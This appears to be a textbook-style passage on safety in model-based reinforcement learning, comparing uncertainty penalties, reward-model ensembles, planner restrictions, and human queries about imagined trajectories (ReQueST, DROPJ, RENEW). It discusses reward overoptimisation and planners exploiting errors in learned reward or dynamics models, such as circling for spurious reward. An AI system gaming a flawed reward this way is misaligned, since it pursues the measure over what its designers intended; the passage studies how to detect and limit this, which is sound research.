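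### When uncertainty is a poor guide to danger

A model's uncertainty is an unreliable measure of danger, because the model can be certain about something dangerous or uncertain about something harmless. Wang's July 2026 workshop paper, *Learning from World Feedback*, shows what happens when engineers use uncertainty this way.

A simulated robot crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measures distances with a lidar, a laser scanner, along 32 directions, but doesn't directly observe how the obstacles move. The planner compares 50 sequences of ten actions and picks the one that ends nearest the goal, after adding λ times a risk term to the cost. Wang kept the dynamics model and the planner the same and tried four risk terms:

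- the uncertainty of the dynamics model
- the output of a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps, each labelled by whether a collision followed
- the shortest lidar distance along the plan
- the time until the plan brings the robot too close to an obstacle

| Weight λ | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Shortest distance | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
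| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% | 11% |

Each entry is the percentage of 200 episodes that ended in a collision. Penalising uncertainty increased collisions, while each of the other signals reduced them.

Wang attributes the increase to where the model is uncertain. The area around an obstacle is fairly predictable once the robot has seen the obstacle, and the model is least certain in open areas with little training data. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and −0.06 near moving obstacles. A planner that avoids uncertainty therefore moves from open space into narrow gaps, where the predictions are good but a small steering error causes a crash.

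The rise from 26% to 34% is weaker evidence than the falls. If the two sets of 200 episodes were independent, the difference would be about 1.75 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The episodes were paired, with the same start, goal and obstacles under each risk term, so a paired test might be more sensitive. But the test Wang reports for this table instead compares the uncertainty penalty with the learned collision predictor, where the gap is much larger. The 26% baseline is also puzzling because it matches none of the collision rates for the four dynamics models in the paper's main comparison (12%, 14%, 18% and 38%).

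A more basic limitation is that the planner's cost has no term for collisions. It contains the distance to the goal, a small penalty for large actions and the risk term. MOPO's penalty corrects a known reward for errors in the dynamics, and in a driving task that reward would already penalize crashes. Wang's experiment instead uses uncertainty to replace a missing part of the reward. It is a good argument against doing that, but it doesn't test whether an uncertainty penalty helps a planner whose cost already includes collisions.

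The successful signals also had an advantage. The shortest-distance signal compares each simulated position with the current map of obstacles, and a collision is defined as a distance that is too short. The learned predictor is the easiest to carry over to other tasks, but it needs a record of past collisions.

Wang limits the claim to tasks where the robot can't observe everything that matters and where a small change in action can turn a safe outcome into a failure. Uncertainty penalties work better in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics. The comparison of risk terms comes from a single simulated navigation task.

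More accurate dynamics didn't reduce collisions much either. Training one of the models on 400 episodes instead of 25 cut its prediction error from 3.42 to 1.01, but its collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%. Wang attributes this to unseen obstacle movements shifting the predicted costs of all candidate plans by similar amounts, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

One practical recommendation from this work is to check a risk signal against real outcomes before using it. The *AUC* of a signal is the probability that it is higher in a random state followed by a collision than in a random state that isn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Model uncertainty had an AUC of 0.60, the learned predictor 0.97 and the shortest distance 1.00, which is the same order as their effect on collisions. Wang suggests rejecting any signal below 0.65. Three signals in one task can't establish that cutoff,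 but the check takes little effort wherever labelled outcomes exist.

### Comparing several reward models

Uncertainty about the reward must be estimated differently, commonly with an *ensemble* of reward models trained separately, often from different random starting points. A large spread in their predictions suggests that the input is unfamiliar, as with the dynamics models that MaxInfoRL compares.

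Suppose three reward models score the empty door in the left corridor at 1.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and all three score the other doors correctly. A greedy planner that uses only the first model opens the empty door. The empty door's average score is 0.53 and its lowest is −0.1, so a planner that ranks doors by their average or lowest score opens the best door.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for the variance between members. As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a gold reward model replaced human judgment. Almost every ensemble did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the lowest score and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but using the mean led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the training labels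 were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

The mean is a weaker safeguard than the lowest score. If one of three models overrates a plan by 10 points, the mean still overrates it by 3.3, which can be enough to put it near the top of a large batch. The lowest score is too high only when all three models overrate the same plan. If each model independently overrates one plan in 1,000, all three overrate one plan in a billion. The chance that a batch of 1,000 plans contains an overrated one then falls from 63% with a single model to about one in a million with the lowest of three scores.

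Real errors are rarely independent, because members trained on the same comparisons learn the same mistakes. If all three models overrate just one plan in 10,000, the chance that the same batch contains such a plan is back up to 10%. If people consistently prefer clips in which a robot hand only appears to grasp an object, every member will learn to reward the appearance, and the ensemble will agree on a wrong score. Disagreement among members shows where the data are inconclusive, but it gives no warning where the data support the wrong answer. The labels in the 2023 experiment were wrong at random, so it can't show how well ensembles work when most people make the same mistake.

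Training several large reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an alternative that needs less, a single network with three separate output layers. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, it reached about the same gold reward as three full models, and both avoided the decline that a single model showed. But the three outputs share nearly all of their network, so an error in the shared part affects all three.

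### Restricting the planner

In statistics, a very flexible model can fit the noise in a small dataset, and a simpler model then predicts better. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to planning. A planner that searches all possible policies can find one that fits the errors of its dynamics model, so it may do better by searching fewer policies.

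Their theorem splits the loss into two parts. If the planner picks the allowed policy with the highest predicted return, then

lost return ≤ (loss of the best allowed policy) + 2 × (largest error in the predicted return of any allowed policy)

Allowing more policies can only reduce the first part and can only increase the second. The best restriction therefore lies between the strictest one and none at all, and it should loosen as the model improves. Arumugam and colleagues state the theorem for errors in the dynamics, but the proof uses only each policy's true and predicted returns, so it also holds when errors in r̂ make the predictions wrong.

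They tested three restrictions. The first, which Nan Jiang and colleagues had studied in 2015, is to plan with a smaller discount factor than the task's own. The tests used random environments with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. When the dynamics were estimated from 5 to 50 short trajectories, planning with an intermediate discount factor earned the most real reward, and the best discount factor rose with the amount of data.

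A smaller discount factor γ also shortens the effective horizon, which is the only way to stay within the safe horizon if the model can't be improved. It can correct some reward errors too, such as the constant error of 0.05 per step that rewarded the robot for driving in circles. Circling forever has a learned return of 0.05/(1 − γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.99 and 0.5 at γ = 0.9. The best door scores 1.05, so the robot opens it at γ = 0.9 but never does at γ = 0.99. A smaller discount factor can't fix the faulty score of 1.5 for the empty door, because all four doors are equally far away and discounting shrinks their scores by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

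The second restriction makes the planner assume that it will take a random action with probability ε at each future step. Plans that work only through one exact sequence of actions then lose value, including those that depend on an error in the model. Intermediate values of ε did best, and the best value fell as the data increased. The results nearly mirrored those for the discount factor. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that the two may work the same way because random actions make distant states less predictable and so give them less weight in the plan. The guaranteed limit on the loss of value from this restriction is loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 could lose up to 5.3 of a possible 10.

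For the third restriction, they limited the size of the policy's neural network in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They trained a dynamics model on 40,000 recorded episodes, then used it to train policies with 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Larger policies kept scoring higher in the learned model, but performance in the real game got worse beyond about 250 units.

In all three cases, the right amount of restriction depends on how wrong the model is, and engineers can't determine it from the predicted return. In the Lunar Lander test, choosing by predicted return would have favoured the largest network. Engineers need some trials in the real environment to find the right amount.

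### Asking people about imagined behaviour

The methods so far leave the errors in the models and are meant to limit the damage. Another approach is to find the errors first by showing people what the agent might do.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST, which starts from a dynamics model trained on recordings. The method searches for the imagined trajectories that would be most informative for a person to label, such as those on which several reward models disagree or those with very high scores. If the person labels a high-scoring trajectory as bad, this reveals the exploit before the agent can use it. The reward model then trains on the new labels, and the search starts again.

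In tests with simulated users on image classification, two-dimensional navigation and a car-racing game, ReQueST learned accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods. The most informative trajectories to ask about are often unrealistic, and the best balance between informativeness and realism differed from task to task. The method assumes that a user can tell good behaviour from bad by looking at it.

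Searching for the best questions takes time. Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on their racing game with a real user and needed more than three minutes to generate each 50-step clip. The best version used 75 clips, which meant about four hours of waiting. Their own method, DROPJ, replaces the search with a person at a keyboard:

1. Engineers train a dynamics model on recorded drives without rewards.
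2. A person drives in the learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately makes mistakes.
3. People compare pairs of clips from these imagined drives and say whether each clip is safe. A reward model learns from the answers.
4. The agent plans with both models on the real track.

In the basic game, the second step took ten drives of about 30 seconds each. The third took 500 answers, or a little over an hour. Asking for safety judgments added about half a second to each answer.

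With those judgments, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with models trained on plain preferences, and it slowed down before bends instead of cutting across them. This safer driving came with a lower return than the best plain-preference version achieved. A car trained on a second person's labels for the same clips never touched the grass in its test drives and had an average return of 2,086. An agent that trained on the true reward in the real game reached about 2,800, but drove on the grass for roughly 50,000 steps while learning.

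These comparisons used ten test drives with the best model of each type. They show how the cars differ across tracks, but not how much a method's results would vary if the researchers trained it again. Kazantzidis and colleagues also present a proof that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. The argument shows that a safety label has a stronger effect on an uncertain prediction than an ordinary label does, but it doesn't put a limit on how often the car will leave the road.

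The method tolerated wrong answers about pairs where both clips were safe much better than wrong answers about pairs with unsafe driving. The car still stayed almost entirely on the road when 60% of the answers about safe pairs were corrupted, but performance broke down once about 15% of the answers about unsafe pairs were wrong. When the two labellers both answered, they disagreed on only 2% of the unsafe pairs, compared with 23% of the safe pairs.

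A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and each hazard got its own label weight. Raising the weight of one hazard usually reduced that kind of accident and increased another. The hazards also interacted, because lowering the weight for hitting other cars led to more collisions, some of which knocked the agent into potholes.

People judge clips from the learned simulator, so its flaws limit what they can teach. Both labellers skipped 172 of 600 pairs, some because the images showed impossible things and others because the behaviour was ambiguous. The simulator also has to be trained on failures to show convincing ones. Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately included some unsafe driving in the 600 drives they recorded for the basic game. With 25 recordings the car still drove surprisingly well, but with ten it could barely drive.

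The reward model also learned unintended cues. The car coped when the researchers changed the colour of only the road or only the grass, but did much worse when they changed both, probably because the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green.

### Correcting the dynamics with judgments of realism

Asking people which behaviour is better can make things worse if the error is in the dynamics model. For example, in one simulated run through a maze, the agent walks around a wall and reaches the goal in seven steps. In another, it passes through the wall and arrives in three. A person asked which run is better may well choose the faster one. The reward model then learns to favour the shortcut, and the planner will try to send the agent through a real wall. The same person would reject the shortcut if asked which run is more realistic.

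Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use the second question to train the dynamics model itself. They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace the summed reward of each clip with the logarithm of its probability under the dynamics model. For two one-step clips, A and B, this gives

P(A judged more realistic) = p̂(A) / [p̂(A) + p̂(B)]

where p̂ is the model's probability for the predicted step. Suppose the model gives passing through the wall a probability of 0.6 and stopping in front of it 0.3. It then expects a judge to choose stopping only a third of the time. When the judge does choose it, training raises the probability of stopping and lowers that of passing through.

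A comparison contains far less information than a recorded transition, which gives the whole next state. Starting from an untrained model, the method needed around a million comparisons to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and requests comparisons mostly for states where the dynamics models in an ensemble disagree.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on mazes with 1,600 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly.

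| Maze | Before | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 by 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 20 by 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, random questions made the trained model worse, while RENEW improved it. But on two simple control problems with continuous states, random questions worked better than RENEW when the number of comparisons per training step was small.

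In these experiments, a program rather than a person compared the predictions. It knew the true dynamics and always picked the prediction closer to the truth. People can easily spot an agent walking through a wall, but they would struggle to say which of two slightly different skids is more realistic.

The study also measured prediction accuracy, not whether an agent that plans with the repaired model earns more reward. An accuracy of 97.2% still leaves many errors for a planner to exploit. If errors were spread evenly over a 20-step path, the repair would raise the chance that the model predicts every step correctly only from 7% to 57%. Choosing questions by disagreement also tends to miss errors that all the models share, as a reward ensemble does. If all the dynamics models confidently predict that the agent can pass through a particular wall, RENEW will seldom ask about that wall.
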